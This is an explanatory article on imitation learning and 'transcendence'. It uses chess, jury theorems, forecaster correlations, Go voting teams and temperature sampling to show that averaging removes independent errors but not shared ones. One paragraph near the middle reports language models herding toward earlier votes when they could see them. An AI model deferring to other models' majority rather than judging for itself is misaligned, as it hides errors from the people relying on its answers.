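# Why averaging many imperfect demonstrators removes their independent errors but not the errors they share

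## How could a copy of many imperfect people outperform each of them?

Imitation learning trains a computer program by example. Engineers collect records of what people did in many situations, such as the move a chess player chose or the next word a writer put down, and adjust the program until it predicts those choices well. The people in the records are the program's demonstrators. Research papers often call them "experts", but in the chess experiments on this subject they were players of below-average strength.

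*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model trained only to copy people can sometimes get better results than the best of them, an effect the paper calls "transcendence." The paper starts from the expectation that such a model can at best match the people who produced its data. Training doesn't reward the model for succeeding at what those people were trying to do. A chess player tries to win, but the model is graded only on how well it predicts the player's moves, including blunders. If the player was about to leave a queen where the opponent could take it for free, the correct prediction is that same blunder. A perfect copy of mediocre players would therefore seem to be a mediocre player.

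### The auditorium

Zhang and Malach (2024) explain the effect with a story in *Transcendence*, a blog post with the same title as the paper. Ben, who has never played chess, plays Shannon, a decent player rated 1400, in front of a huge audience. Ratings measure playing strength, and the average player has about 1500. The people in the audience are rated 1000, so they know the game but are not very good at it, and they all want Ben to win. Whenever it is his turn, everyone shouts a move, and Ben plays the one he hears loudest.

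A 1000-rated player often blunders several times in a game, but different people blunder at different moments. When Shannon attacks Ben's queen, some people in the hall miss the threat and shout something irrelevant, but more people notice it and drown them out. The same thing happens on the next move, with different people making the mistakes. Ben therefore avoids nearly all the scattered blunders, and Zhang and Malach expect him to give Shannon a competitive game. They say a real chess program, Maia 1, inspired their work. Other researchers trained it to predict the moves of players rated 1100 to 1200, and it consistently plays at around 1500.

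Suppose that in a certain position 40% of the players in the hall would find the good move, and the other 60% would split among a dozen worse moves, none chosen by more than 10% of the hall. A player picked at random is more likely to get this position wrong than right. Ben gets it right almost every time because he plays the hall's most common choice, and the good move is at least four times as common as any other.

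Zhang and Malach describe Ben as following the majority, but he needs only a plurality, meaning more calls for the good move than for any other single move. Their condition that most of the hall must not lapse at the same time is therefore a little stricter than necessary, because the good move can still get the most calls when most people are wrong in different ways.

Suppose instead that Shannon has a rook that looks free, but if Ben's queen takes it, Shannon wins the queen on the next move. (Zhang and colleagues illustrate their paper with a similar position, although there the model's most likely move was safe.) If 55% of the hall see the free rook and miss the reply, 40% see the danger, and 5% shout other things, the loudest call is to take the rook. Ben takes it and loses his queen, and probably the game.

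On this move, Ben had no chance of avoiding the trap, while a random member of the hall would have had a 45% chance. A bigger hall wouldn't have helped him, since 55% of ten times as many people of the same kind would still fall into the trap.

### From a hall of people to a list of probabilities

In place of the hall, a trained model has a probability distribution over next actions, which assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Whenever the records show a person taking some action, training slightly raises the model's probability for that action in that situation and lowers the others. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the probabilities settle at the frequencies in the records. In the position with the tempting rook, a perfect imitator would give 55% to the capture, 40% to the safe move and 5% to everything else,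 the same split as in the hall. This is the mixture distribution, the average of the demonstrators' own probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues trained their chess models on plain-text game records, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6", with the result at the end of each game. The models received no rules, board positions, player ratings, or labels distinguishing good moves from bad ones.

Unlike the auditorium, a database of games often holds only one person's answer to a question. A large database contains many people's replies to a common opening position, but from about the sixteenth move until the endgame, most positions occur only once. For those positions, the model has to work out what a crowd would have done from other positions that resemble them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this as a gap between their practice and their theory, in which every demonstrator has an answer for every situation.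 Their evidence that the model can do this is a map of its internal representations, on which related positions form clusters. The map is only suggestive, though a model that could not generalise in some such way would presumably play badly in the middle of every game.

The model can choose an action from its list by sampling, which means drawing one at random according to the probabilities. A model that samples will take the bait 55 times in 100, as often as the hall would. In the earlier position, with the dozen scattered mistakes, it will go wrong 60 times in 100, even though each mistake is rare. It plays as if a new randomly chosen member of the hall made each move. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such a player can never beat the best of its demonstrators.

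Temperature is a setting that adjusts the probabilities before a move is drawn. At 1 it leaves them unchanged. Below 1 it shifts probability from the less likely moves to the more likely ones, and near 0 the model picks the most likely move almost every time. Above 1 it evens out the probabilities, so unlikely moves come up more often. Lowering the temperature happens after training and adds no knowledge of chess. Ben's rule of always playing the loudest call is equivalent to a temperature near 0.

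### Keeping score

To show that a copy outperforms its demonstrators, researchers need a measure of performance that does not come from the demonstrators' own choices. They use reward, a numerical score for how good an action is in a given situation. In pure imitation learning, only the people evaluating the model receive this score, and the model never does. Zhang and colleagues define transcendence as the case in which the model's average reward over a set of test situations is higher than that of the best single demonstrator. Because this is an average, a model could fall for the tempting rook every time and still transcend if it gained enough in other positions.

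Chess offers two measures, one for whole games and one for single moves. For whole games there are ratings. The difference between two players' ratings translates into an expected score, which is the chance of winning plus half the chance of a draw. In the official conversion table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, a player who is 100 points stronger can expect 0.64 points per game, and the expectation rises to 0.76 at a difference of 200 points, 0.92 at 400 and 0.96 at 500. The formula in University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of course notes on chess statistics, gives nearly the same values. For a rating advantage of $d$ points,

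$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

Only the difference enters, so 200 points are supposed to mean the same thing between two beginners as between two masters.

In the auditorium, one member of the hall, rated 400 points below Shannon, could expect to score about 8 points in 100 games against her. For Ben to score evenly with her, the shouting has to be worth about 400 rating points, a large gain from people who could not match her alone.

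These figures are only a rough guide to the chess experiments, because the games came from Lichess, a free chess website that uses the Glicko-2 rating system instead of FIDE's. As *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* explains, Glicko-2 also measures how uncertain each rating is, which FIDE's older system does not. According to Lichess' *Chess rating systems*, new players start at 1500, the median stays close to that number, and ratings compare players only within one pool. A player rated 1000 on Lichess is therefore about 500 points below the typical Lichess player and would score perhaps 4 points in 100 games against them. That rating has no FIDE equivalent to look up, and FIDE does not publish ratings below 1400.

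Zhang and colleagues evaluate single moves with Stockfish, a free chess engine, which is a program that analyses positions and picks out the strongest moves. Stockfish searches through possible moves and replies, on the assumption that each side will choose its best option, and uses a small neural network to evaluate the positions it reaches. It then gives a score tied to the chance of winning. According to its documentation, +1.0 corresponds to a 50% chance of a win, while 0.0 means equal chances for both sides and an almost certain draw. Zhang and colleagues use Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning as the reward for a move.

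An engine can serve as the judge because it is much stronger than everyone it judges. The University at Buffalo notes put the top engines at over 3600, while only 13 people have ever reached 2800. On FIDE's table, a gap of that size rounds to an expected score of 1.00. The notes therefore treat a strong engine's evaluations as the objective values of moves, which seems safe enough for grading 1000-rated players. However, these evaluations assume competent replies, so Stockfish may rate a crude trap poorly even though it works on most weak opponents and wins many games at that level.

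### Scattered slips and slow clocks

Ben loses his queen in one version of the story and keeps it in the other, although the players in the hall are equally weak in both. The outcome depends on how their mistakes relate to each other.

Ten people copy a long telephone number from a poster. One swaps two digits, another reads a 1 as a 7, a third leaves his finger on a key too long. These are independent errors: that one person made a given slip is no reason to expect it from anyone else. Lay the ten copies side by side, take the most common digit in each place, and the correct number will very probably come out, even if most of the copies contain a slip somewhere. (A chess game is like this too, with moves in the place of digits, which is why Ben can outplay a hall in which everybody blunders.)

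If ten people read the time from a station clock that runs five minutes slow, their answers will agree, but all will be five minutes behind, which is a shared error. Asking another ninety people who use the same clock would make the answer look more reliable without making it more accurate.

Demonstrators can make the same error without ever speaking to each other if something in the situation pushes many of them the same way. For example, chess players who have learned what a rook is worth are tempted to take one that looks free, even when taking it is a mistake. So keeping the demonstrators apart, or hiding their answers from one another, would not by itself make their errors independent.

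Most real mistakes are probably partly shared, somewhere between the independent errors in the telephone number example and the shared error in the clock example. A bait that attracts 20% of the hall draws far more people than random slips would, but it doesn't harm Ben as long as 40% call the good move. A shared error survives the vote only when more people call it than call the right answer.

Ben cannot tell from the noise which situation he is in. When the whole hall shouts one move, it may be the only good one, or the people shouting may all have fallen for the same trap. Likewise, when a model puts 90% on one move, that number reflects how popular the move is among the demonstrators, not how good it is. Telling the two cases apart requires a judge from outside the crowd. Chess has one in the engine Stockfish, and few other human activities have an equivalent, which is a large part of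 chess's appeal for such research.

A program that copies many people and always takes their most common action avoids the mistakes they make independently, so it can outperform every one of them. But when a mistake is more common than the right answer, the program makes it too, and more consistently than the people did. The outcome depends on the kind of error, and this reasoning doesn't show how much human error is of each kind.

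## Why does averaging cancel independent errors and leave shared ones?

The difference between independent and shared errors is easiest to see in numerical estimates. Each estimate is too high or too low by a definite amount, so errors can add up or cancel. Votes work similarly, except that voting can make a group less accurate than its individual members.

### The error of an average

Suppose $n$ people estimate the same quantity. The error of person $i$ has two parts:

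$$e_i = b + u_i.$$

The common bias $b$ is the same for everybody. For the readers of the slow station clock, it is five minutes. The personal part $u_i$ differs from one person to the next. It averages zero, and its variance, the average of its square, is $s^2$. We assume for now that the personal parts are independent.

Averaging does nothing to the bias, since $n$ copies of $b$ divided by $n$ are still $b$. The personal parts are positive for some people and negative for others, so they partly cancel. Variances of independent quantities add, which gives the sum of the personal parts a variance of $ns^2$. Dividing a quantity by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, so the average of the personal parts has variance $s^2/n$. The expected squared error of the crowd's mean is therefore

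$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}.$$

If $b = 3$ and $s = 10$, one person has an expected squared error of 9 + 100 = 109. Averaging ten people reduces it to 19, a hundred to 10, and a thousand to 9.1, but no crowd gets below 9. In the units of the original estimate, the typical error falls from about 10.4 for one person to about 3.2 for a hundred, and larger crowds barely reduce it further.

In this example, the personal part makes up more than nine tenths of one person's squared error, so averaging looks very effective at first. Adding 3 to every estimate doesn't change their spread, so someone who has only the estimates can work out $s$ but not $b$, the shared error that remains after averaging. Judging by the spread, the mean of a thousand people's estimates would seem accurate to about 0.3, when it is off by about 3.

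Francis Galton's ox is the standard example of averaging that works. Visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and Galton analysed the 787 legible tickets in *Nature* in 1907. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The mean, which he supplied later, was 1,197. Half of the guesses lay between 1,162 and 1,236 pounds. With that much scatter, chance alone would put the mean of 787 guesses two or three pounds off. The mean was off by only one pound, so the crowd's shared error must have been close to zero. The contest is therefore good evidence that averaging removes personal errors, but it can't show what averaging does to a substantial shared error.

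### A hundred judges who count as five

Personal errors are rarely independent. Let $r$ be the correlation between the personal parts of any two people: 0 if the errors have no tendency to rise and fall together, and 1 if they move in lockstep. The variance of the sum now contains $n$ variances of $s^2$ and also $n(n-1)$ covariances of $rs^2$, one for each ordered pair of people. After division by $n^2$, the variance of the average is

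$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right).$$

A bigger crowd shrinks the second term in the brackets and leaves the first alone. With a hundred people and $r = 0.2$, the brackets come to 0.208. Independent judges would reach the same precision with $1/0.208$ people, or about 4.8. The general formula for this effective number of independent judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r},$$

and it can never exceed $1/r$, which is 5 in this case. The formula goes back to Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, who call the upper limits "remarkably low".

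| Correlation $r$ | 10 people count as | 100 people count as | Unlimited crowd counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

A correlation of 0.01 between two people's errors is too small to notice, but it makes a hundred people worth only about fifty independent ones, because the small overlaps among their 4,950 pairs add up. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) describes the information gained from one more correlated expert as usually very little. At $r = 0.2$, the eleventh expert adds about a tenth as much as an independent one would.

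Correlations between economists' forecast errors can be far higher than these. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied the U.S. Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey that has had about 40 participants since 1990. At the shortest horizon, they estimated that the correlation between forecasters' errors was 0.80 for economic growth and 0.58 for inflation. With those correlations, the average of an unlimited number of forecasters would be only about as accurate as the average of 1.25 independent ones for growth and 1.7 for inflation. By their estimates, averaging fifteen forecasters lowers the expected squared error by only about 18% for growth and about 39% for inflation, and the first five provide most of that gain.

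The formula seems to require that all forecasters have the same error variance and that every pair has the same covariance, which isn't true of the real forecasters. Diebold and colleagues prove that the formula still holds exactly for the average performance of randomly picked groups of a given size, with the average variance and average covariance in place of the common values. Their calculation also treats the errors as averaging zero over time, so a lasting bias shared by the whole panel would show up in their figures as correlation.

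However strong the correlation, the average of a set of numbers comes with a guarantee. If the estimates are $x_i$, their mean is $\bar{x}$ and the true value is $t$, then

$$(\bar{x} - t)^2 = \text{average of } (x_i - t)^2 \; - \; \text{average of } (x_i - \bar{x})^2.$$

The squared error of the crowd's mean estimate equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Because variance can't be negative, the mean's squared error is never larger than the members' average. The mean can easily be worse than the best member, who may have no bias. Majority voting lacks even the guarantee of matching the average member, so a vote can be less accurate than the average voter.

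### Counting votes

Chess players cannot average their moves, since there is no legal move halfway between taking a rook and leaving it alone. They have to count votes instead. The mathematics of counting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 published a theorem about juries. He assumed that

- there are two options, of which one is correct;
- every voter has the same probability $p$ of choosing the correct one, and $p$ is greater than one half;
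- the voters are right or wrong independently of each other;
- the majority decides.

Under these assumptions, a larger jury is more likely to be right than a smaller one (with odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches 1 as the jury grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority of an 11-person jury is right about 75% of the time, and the majority of a 101-person jury about 98%.

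Adding two voters to an odd-sized jury can change the verdict only if it was decided by a single vote and both new voters oppose the winning side. Two right votes can correct a jury that was wrong by one vote, and two wrong votes can overturn a jury that was right by one vote. Among juries decided by one vote, a share $p$ was right and a share $1-p$ was wrong, so corrections are proportional to $(1-p)p^2$ and new errors to $p(1-p)^2$. With $p = 0.6$, there are three corrections for every two new errors, so each added pair helps on balance. With $p = 0.4$, the ratio reverses and each added pair does harm on balance, so that a majority of 101 voters is right about 2% of the time.

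In chess, as in the auditorium, the right answer needs only a plurality of the votes. As the number of independent voters grows, each move's share of the votes approaches the probability that a single voter picks it, so the move with the highest probability wins, even if that probability is 0.2. Christian List and Robert Goodin generalised Condorcet's theorem to plurality voting, requiring only that each voter be more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one.

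The crowd size needed depends on the gap between the leading options. In the auditorium position, where 40% find the good move and no bad one attracts more than 10%, a few dozen voters are plenty. If 42% find the right move and 40% prefer the same wrong one, the right move will come out ahead somewhat less than 60% of the time with a hundred voters, and raising that to 98% takes about 8,000. A trained model that has learned the probabilities accurately avoids this problem, because at a temperature near 0 it acts like an unlimited crowd.

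### Three crowds of equal skill

The average member of a crowd finds the right move in 70 of 100 chess positions. That figure alone does not determine how often the crowd's vote will be right.

| How the members' mistakes fall | Average member | Vote of a large crowd |
|---|---|---|
| In every position, each member independently has a 70% chance of being right | 70 | nearly 100 |
| All members are right in the same 70 positions and wrong in the other 30 | 70 | 70 |
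| 90% are right in 60 positions; in the other 40, 40% are right and the rest agree on one wrong move | 70 | 60 |

When the demonstrators' mistakes are independent, Condorcet's theorem applies and the right move wins the vote by a wide margin in every position. But if everyone fails in the same 30 positions, nobody knows the right move there, so no way of counting the votes can find it.

The crowd that scores 60 has that knowledge, but voting discards it. Its members average $0.9 \times 60 + 0.4 \times 40 = 70$ right answers. In the 60 easier positions, voting raises the score from 54 to 60. In the 40 harder ones, it lowers the score from 16 to 0, because 60% of the crowd votes for the same wrong move.

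In the harder positions, the result depends on how the mistaken members divide their votes. If they split evenly among three wrong moves, each wrong move gets 20% of the votes and the right move wins with 40%. The crowd's score then goes from 60 to 100, although each member's accuracy is unchanged.

The vote can score even lower than 60. Suppose everybody is right in 40 positions, and in the other 60 just under half are right while the rest agree on one wrong move. The average member still scores about 70, but the vote scores 40. So a researcher who knows only that the members average 70 can't tell whether their vote will score 40, 100 or something in between. She also needs to know how their mistakes overlap in each position.

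Averaging numbers is safer than voting because the mean reflects how many people gave each estimate. If 60% of people estimate 13 and 40% estimate 10, the mean is 11.8, whereas a vote returns 13 and discards the minority's estimate. Discarding minority answers makes voting good at removing rare mistakes, but it also removes rare insights.

### Bias, common causes and copying

The phrase "shared error" covers a lasting bias, a common cause and plain copying, and each of them calls for a different remedy.

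A lasting bias, like the slow clock's, is the same in every situation. It can exist even when people's personal errors are uncorrelated, so finding no correlation between their errors does not prove that their average is accurate. This kind of bias is also the easiest to correct, because someone who checks the clock once against a reliable source can add five minutes to every later reading.

The error from a common cause changes with the situation. A misleading witness deceives most of one jury, and an unexpected recession spoils most forecasts for one year. Diebold and colleagues describe the simplest version, in which each forecaster's error is the sum of a shock that hits everyone and noise specific to that forecaster. Averaging the forecasts removes the noise but leaves the shock. The shocks differ from one quarter to the next and may average out to zero over time, so a fixed correction,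 like the five minutes for the clock, can't remove them.

Shared evidence is another common cause. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models a judge's estimate as a weighted average of cues, such as medical tests or past share prices, plus random noise. If two judges give the same cues the same weights, their estimates differ only by noise. When the variance of the noise is a quarter of the variance of the noise-free estimate, their estimates correlate at $1/(1+0.25) = 0.8$. Judges who each use a single, different cue will still tend to agree if the cues are positively correlated.

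Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast the magazine's annual sales of pages from the same five pieces of information. Their estimates correlated at 0.60 on average. The formula for the effective number of judges uses the correlation between errors, which can differ from the correlation between estimates. Thirteen perfect forecasters, for example, would agree completely and make no errors. In the cue model, noisier judges are also less correlated, so a low correlation may just mean that the judges are careless.

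Copying reduces the number of judgements behind the votes. Suppose that voters who are right 60% of the time sometimes drop their own opinion and repeat that of a leader, who is also right 60% of the time. Let $c$ be the probability that a voter does this. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only by ignoring the leader and then judging correctly, which has probability $0.6(1-c)$. This is above one half only if $c$ is less than one sixth. If people copy more often than that, the majority of a very large crowd is wrong whenever the leader is, so millions of voters are no more reliable than the leader alone. The statistician Philip Boland proved the general version: if the voters and the leader are each right with probability $p$, the limit on $c$ is $1 - 1/(2p)$.

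AI models can copy in this way too. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025) describes an experiment in which models answered difficult science questions and voted on each other's answers. When the models could see earlier votes, the rate at which they selected the answer that had received the first vote rose from 54.1% to 67.8%. In the logs, models cited the existing majority as a reason for their choice. This is evidence of herding, but it doesn't by itself show that accuracy fell, since the first vote may often have been right.

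Hiding each vote from the other voters would have prevented this copying. But a model trained on records of human behaviour usually can't tell copied choices from independent ones. If 600 players make the same move, each may have thought it through, or one may have thought it through and the other 599 learned it from that player. The training data contains the move 600 times either way, so the model gives it the same probability.

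### Jury theorems for dependent votes

Condorcet's assumption of independence is so unrealistic that later researchers tried to do without it. Three voters are enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose each is right 60% of the time and the correlation between any two votes is 0.5. This is the case, for instance, if the number of right votes has these probabilities:

| Right votes | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
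|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 43.2% | 14.4% | 21.6% | 20.8% |

The majority is right 57.6% of the time, which is worse than a single voter. With independent votes it would have been right 64.8% of the time. If the votes depend on each other only through correlations between pairs, as in this example, three voters do better than one only when the correlation is below one third.

Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2009), in *Optimal Jury Design For Homogeneous Juries With Correlated Votes*, analyse juries in which every vote is equally likely to be right and every pair of votes is equally correlated. They find that correlation does not affect the chance of a correct verdict when a certain number of votes is required. More correlation lowers that chance if fewer votes are required and raises it if more are required. Correlation can help when more votes are required because correlated voters reach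 near-unanimity more often, including when they are right.

A crowd can tolerate some kinds of dependence between its members. Marcus Pivato proved that a very large crowd still finds the right answer, under a suitable voting rule, if the average covariance between its members shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows. For example, a crowd of 4,000 people in families of four, where each family always votes the same way, still contains 1,000 independent judgements, and each new family adds another. But Pivato's result doesn't apply when people everywhere are prone to the same error, because the average correlation then stays the same however many people join.

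We can instead consider one problem at a time. Once we fix everything about the problem that affects many voters, such as the misleading witness or the bad light, the remaining causes of error are particular to each voter, and independence becomes believable again. But on a problem with a misleading witness, most voters will probably be wrong, so Condorcet's other assumption, that each voter is more likely right than wrong, is no longer believable. That assumption may well hold on average over all problems, but then independence fails, because the voters go wrong together on the difficult ones. Condorcet's theorem needs both assumptions to hold in the same sense, and it is hard to find a sense in which they do.

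Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann avoid this by assuming less competence. They assume that voters are independent and equally able within each problem. They also assume that problems on which a voter's chance of being right is above one half by any given amount are at least as common as problems on which it is below by the same amount. Larger crowds are then still better than smaller ones, but their accuracy no longer has to approach 1. Leaving exact ties aside, it approaches the share of problems on which more than half of the voters tend to be right.

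Suppose that 80% of people are right on each of 75 yes-or-no questions, and 20% are right on each of another 25. The average member scores 65, and as the crowd grows, its score rises towards 75 but no higher. This seems a more realistic picture of crowds than Condorcet's, but even the weaker assumption can fail. In the crowd that scored 60 in the chess positions, 40% of members were right in 40 of the positions, and there were no positions in which 60% were right to balance them, so a larger crowd of this kind does worse than a smaller one.

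### Many copies of one program against many programs

Researchers can control whose errors go into a vote by using computer programs as the voters. In *Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win* (2014), Jiang, Marcolino and colleagues compared teams of programs that vote on each move in Go, a board game in which two players compete for territory. Many Go programs choose their moves partly at random, so even a team made up of copies of one program will not always agree on a move.

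In the paper's theory, every position has a true ranking of the moves from best to worst, and a program's vote results from distorting that ranking twice. First, the program's built-in rules of thumb turn the true ranking into its own biased ranking. Then the randomness in its search distorts the biased ranking to produce its vote. Copies of one program share the biased ranking and differ only in the second step, while different programs differ in both steps.

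The theorem has one part for each kind of team. The error rate of a team of copies stays above some fixed positive level no matter how many copies there are, even if they are copies of the best program. This part needs only two mild conditions. The distortions must not depend on how the moves are labelled, and no program's rules of thumb may virtually always rank the best move first, or always rank it in some other particular place. The formula $b^2 + s^2/n$ explains why the errors remain. The program's biased ranking corresponds to $b$ and the random search to the personal error, and more copies reduce only the random part.

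A team of different programs approaches perfection in nearly every position as the number of programs grows. This requires a stronger condition. A better move must be more likely than a worse one, by some minimum margin, to appear in the top one, the top two, and so on down the ranking. That is enough for plurality voting. For voting rules that compare moves in pairs, Jiang and colleagues use a similar condition on pairs. They show that three standard statistical models of noisy rankings meet the conditions.

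But this favorable result depends on the model's assumption that each program distorts the truth in its own separate way. Each program's fixed bias is then an individual error within the team, so the vote can cancel it. If all the programs had inherited the same misconception, the team would behave like the copies again.

The researchers made different versions of Fuego, a strong open-source program, by setting its parameters at random. Each team chose its moves by plurality vote and played 1,000 games at each team size, on a small board, against the original Fuego, which was stronger than any altered version. The diverse team and the teams of copies both won about 35% of their games with two members and about 40% with five. With 25 members, the diverse team won 57% and the teams of copies won 45.9%, a difference far too large to be chance.

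The copies also improved, as expected if some of a program's errors are random. The diverse team improved about twice as fast and ended up beating an opponent stronger than any of its members. This result is close to what Zhang and colleagues later called transcendence in chess, although here the programs themselves voted, and no model had to learn to predict their choices.

The comparison with the copies is weaker evidence than it may look, because the researchers copied a version of Fuego picked at random from the diverse team for each game. The 45.9% is therefore roughly what copies of an average member achieve, and copies of the strongest program might have done better. Jiang and colleagues recount that earlier experiments did copy the strongest program, and that teams of four to six different programs still did better than the copies. *The Power of Teams that Disagree*, a related paper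 on Go teams, adds that a diverse team of weaker programs does not always beat copies of the best.

One person who plays many games is in some ways like a team of copies. Her habits of thought recur in every game, but her lapses of attention do not. A model that learns only from her games and always picks the move she would most often make should lose many of her lapses but keep her habits. Removing the habits too requires games from players with different habits.

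A winning rate of 57% is far from the perfection that the theorem predicts. Jiang and colleagues give two possible reasons. First, the theorem is about single positions, and in a real game one bad move can waste all the good ones before it. Second, their diverse team may not have been diverse enough. All its members were versions of Fuego, and they may all play some of the same positions badly, whatever their settings.

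## How does low-temperature sampling turn an imitator into a vote?

When a team of Go programs votes on a move, someone can count the votes. A trained imitator has only one list of probabilities for each situation, and the list doesn't show what each demonstrator contributed. Zhang and colleagues built a small mathematical model of imitation to work out when choosing from such a list amounts to taking a vote.

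### The formal model

There are $k$ demonstrators. In situation $x$, such as a chess position, demonstrator $i$ takes action $y$ with probability $f_i(y|x)$. To make one training example, draw a situation at random, pick one of the demonstrators with equal chances, and write down what that person does. Over many examples, the records settle at the mixture distribution

$$\bar{f}(y|x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y|x).$$

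Training penalises the learner by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded action. Suppose people take an action 40% of the time. A learner that gives it 90% receives an average penalty of 1.42, and one that gives it 40% receives 0.67, the lowest average possible. Under the model's assumptions of unlimited data and no restriction on the probabilities the learner can assign, the learner therefore ends up with exactly $\bar{f}$.

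Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of action $y$ in situation $x$, and $R(f)$ for the average reward, over a set of test situations, of someone who acts according to $f$. The learner $\hat{f}$ transcends its demonstrators if

$$R(\hat{f}) > \max_i R(f_i).$$

Only average performance counts, so the learner can transcend the demonstrators even if each situation has a specialist who does better, as long as no demonstrator is a specialist everywhere.

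### A perfect copy earns the average

Proposition 1 in the paper rules out transcendence for a learner that samples from the mixture as it stands. The proof takes two steps:

$$R(\hat{f}) = R(\bar{f}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i)$$

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

Expected reward is the sum of each action's reward times its probability, so averaging the demonstrators' probabilities also averages their expected rewards. An average can't exceed its largest member, so a perfect copy of the demonstrators' average can't beat the best of them, and it matches the best only when all of them are equally good. If three demonstrators find the right move 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, the copy finds it 40% of the time.

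More data or a larger network can't help, since the proof already assumes unlimited data and network size. Something has to change the probabilities nonlinearly, or the demonstrators must have unequal chances of supplying the answer. Zhang and colleagues mention that unequal weights might permit transcendence even at temperature 1, but don't pursue the idea. Taken literally, their definition is never met in their own model. Their remaining propositions apply the same inequality to a learner with a lowered temperature.

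### What a lower temperature does to the odds

The usual formula for temperature $\tau$ raises every probability to the power $1/\tau$ and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}.$$

A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, and 0.25 raises them to the fourth power. Rescaling the results to sum to 1 doesn't change the ratio between any two of them. So if one action is four times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is 16 times as likely at 0.5 and 256 times as likely at 0.25.

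Suppose two pools of demonstrators are both right 40% of the time in a given position. In the scattered pool, 10% play each of six wrong moves. In the shared pool, 50% play the same wrong move and 10% play another.

| Temperature | Scattered pool: right move | Shared pool: right move | Shared pool: common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 38% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 29% | 71% |
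| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 10% | 90% |
| towards 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

In the scattered pool, the right move leads each rival by 4 to 1. At temperature 0.5 the lead grows to 16 to 1, and with six rivals the right move gets 16 parts in 22, or 73%. In the shared pool, the right move trails the common mistake by 4 to 5, which becomes 16 to 25 at temperature 0.5 and 256 to 625 at 0.25. The formula is the same in both pools and contains no reward, so lowering the temperature extends the lead of whichever move is already ahead.

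### The likeliest action against the best demonstrator

By Proposition 2, the learner transcends at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it would transcend by always picking the most likely action.

As the temperature falls towards 0, the probability of the likeliest action tends to 1, or is split equally between actions that tie. The learner's average reward therefore tends to the reward of always picking the likeliest action. If this limit is higher than the best demonstrator's reward, then so is the learner's reward at all sufficiently low temperatures. The converse also holds, because the proposition includes temperature 0, where the learner always picks the likeliest action. So whether the learner beats the best demonstrator at low temperatures depends only on whether always picking the crowd's favourite action does, which the proposition leaves open.

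A learner can also transcend only at middling temperatures. Suppose every demonstrator finds the right move 30% of the time, plays the same wrong move 32% of the time, and spreads the remaining 38% evenly over 38 other moves. At temperature 0.5, the learner finds the right move 46% of the time, which is better than any demonstrator. At 0.1 it finds the right move 34% of the time, and at 0.01 only about twice in a thousand attempts. Moderate cooling nearly eliminates the rare mistakes while the common mistake and the right move still have similar probabilities. Further cooling shifts nearly all the probability to the common mistake, because it started out slightly more likely than the right move. A model that fails to transcend near 0 may therefore still do so at a higher temperature.

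In this vote, the learner in effect counts every move the demonstrators played, including those that departed from a demonstrator's usual choice. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect of low temperature with two demonstrators who have mirror-image faults. Suppose Ada and Bruno each play the right move 40% of the time, and the other 60% of the time Ada plays one wrong move and Bruno plays a different one. If each of them voted for the move they play most often, the right move would get no votes. But in the mixture, the right move has 40% and the two wrong moves have 30% each. As in the auditorium, a plurality is enough, so the learner at low temperature always plays the right move.

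### Mistakes that point in no direction

Proposition 2 needs a crowd whose favourite is right. Propositions 3 and 4 supply two.

Proposition 3 has a single demonstrator. With probability $\rho$, this person picks an action completely at random, and otherwise picks the best one. If $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of available actions and $f^*$ is perfect play, then

$$f_\rho(y|x) = \frac{\rho}{|\mathcal{Y}|} + (1-\rho)\,f^*(y|x).$$

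With 30 legal moves and $\rho = 0.9$, the demonstrator plays each wrong move with probability 3% and the best move with probability 13%. A learner that always picks the most likely move therefore plays perfect chess, even though the demonstrator chooses at random on nine moves out of ten. This works for any $\rho$ below 1.

The learner can get this much from such a bad demonstrator almost entirely because we assumed the mistakes were spread evenly across the wrong moves. If the demonstrator made just as many mistakes but always chose the same wrong move, the best move would be the most common one only when $\rho$ was below one half. At $\rho = 0.9$, the learner would be wrong every time.

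In Proposition 4, the situations fall into $k$ separate regions and each demonstrator knows one of them. The demonstrator plays perfectly inside that region and completely at random outside it. In any situation, then, one demonstrator in $k$ is perfect and the others are guessing:

$$\bar{f}(y|x) = \frac{1}{k}\,f^*(y|x) + \frac{k-1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}.$$

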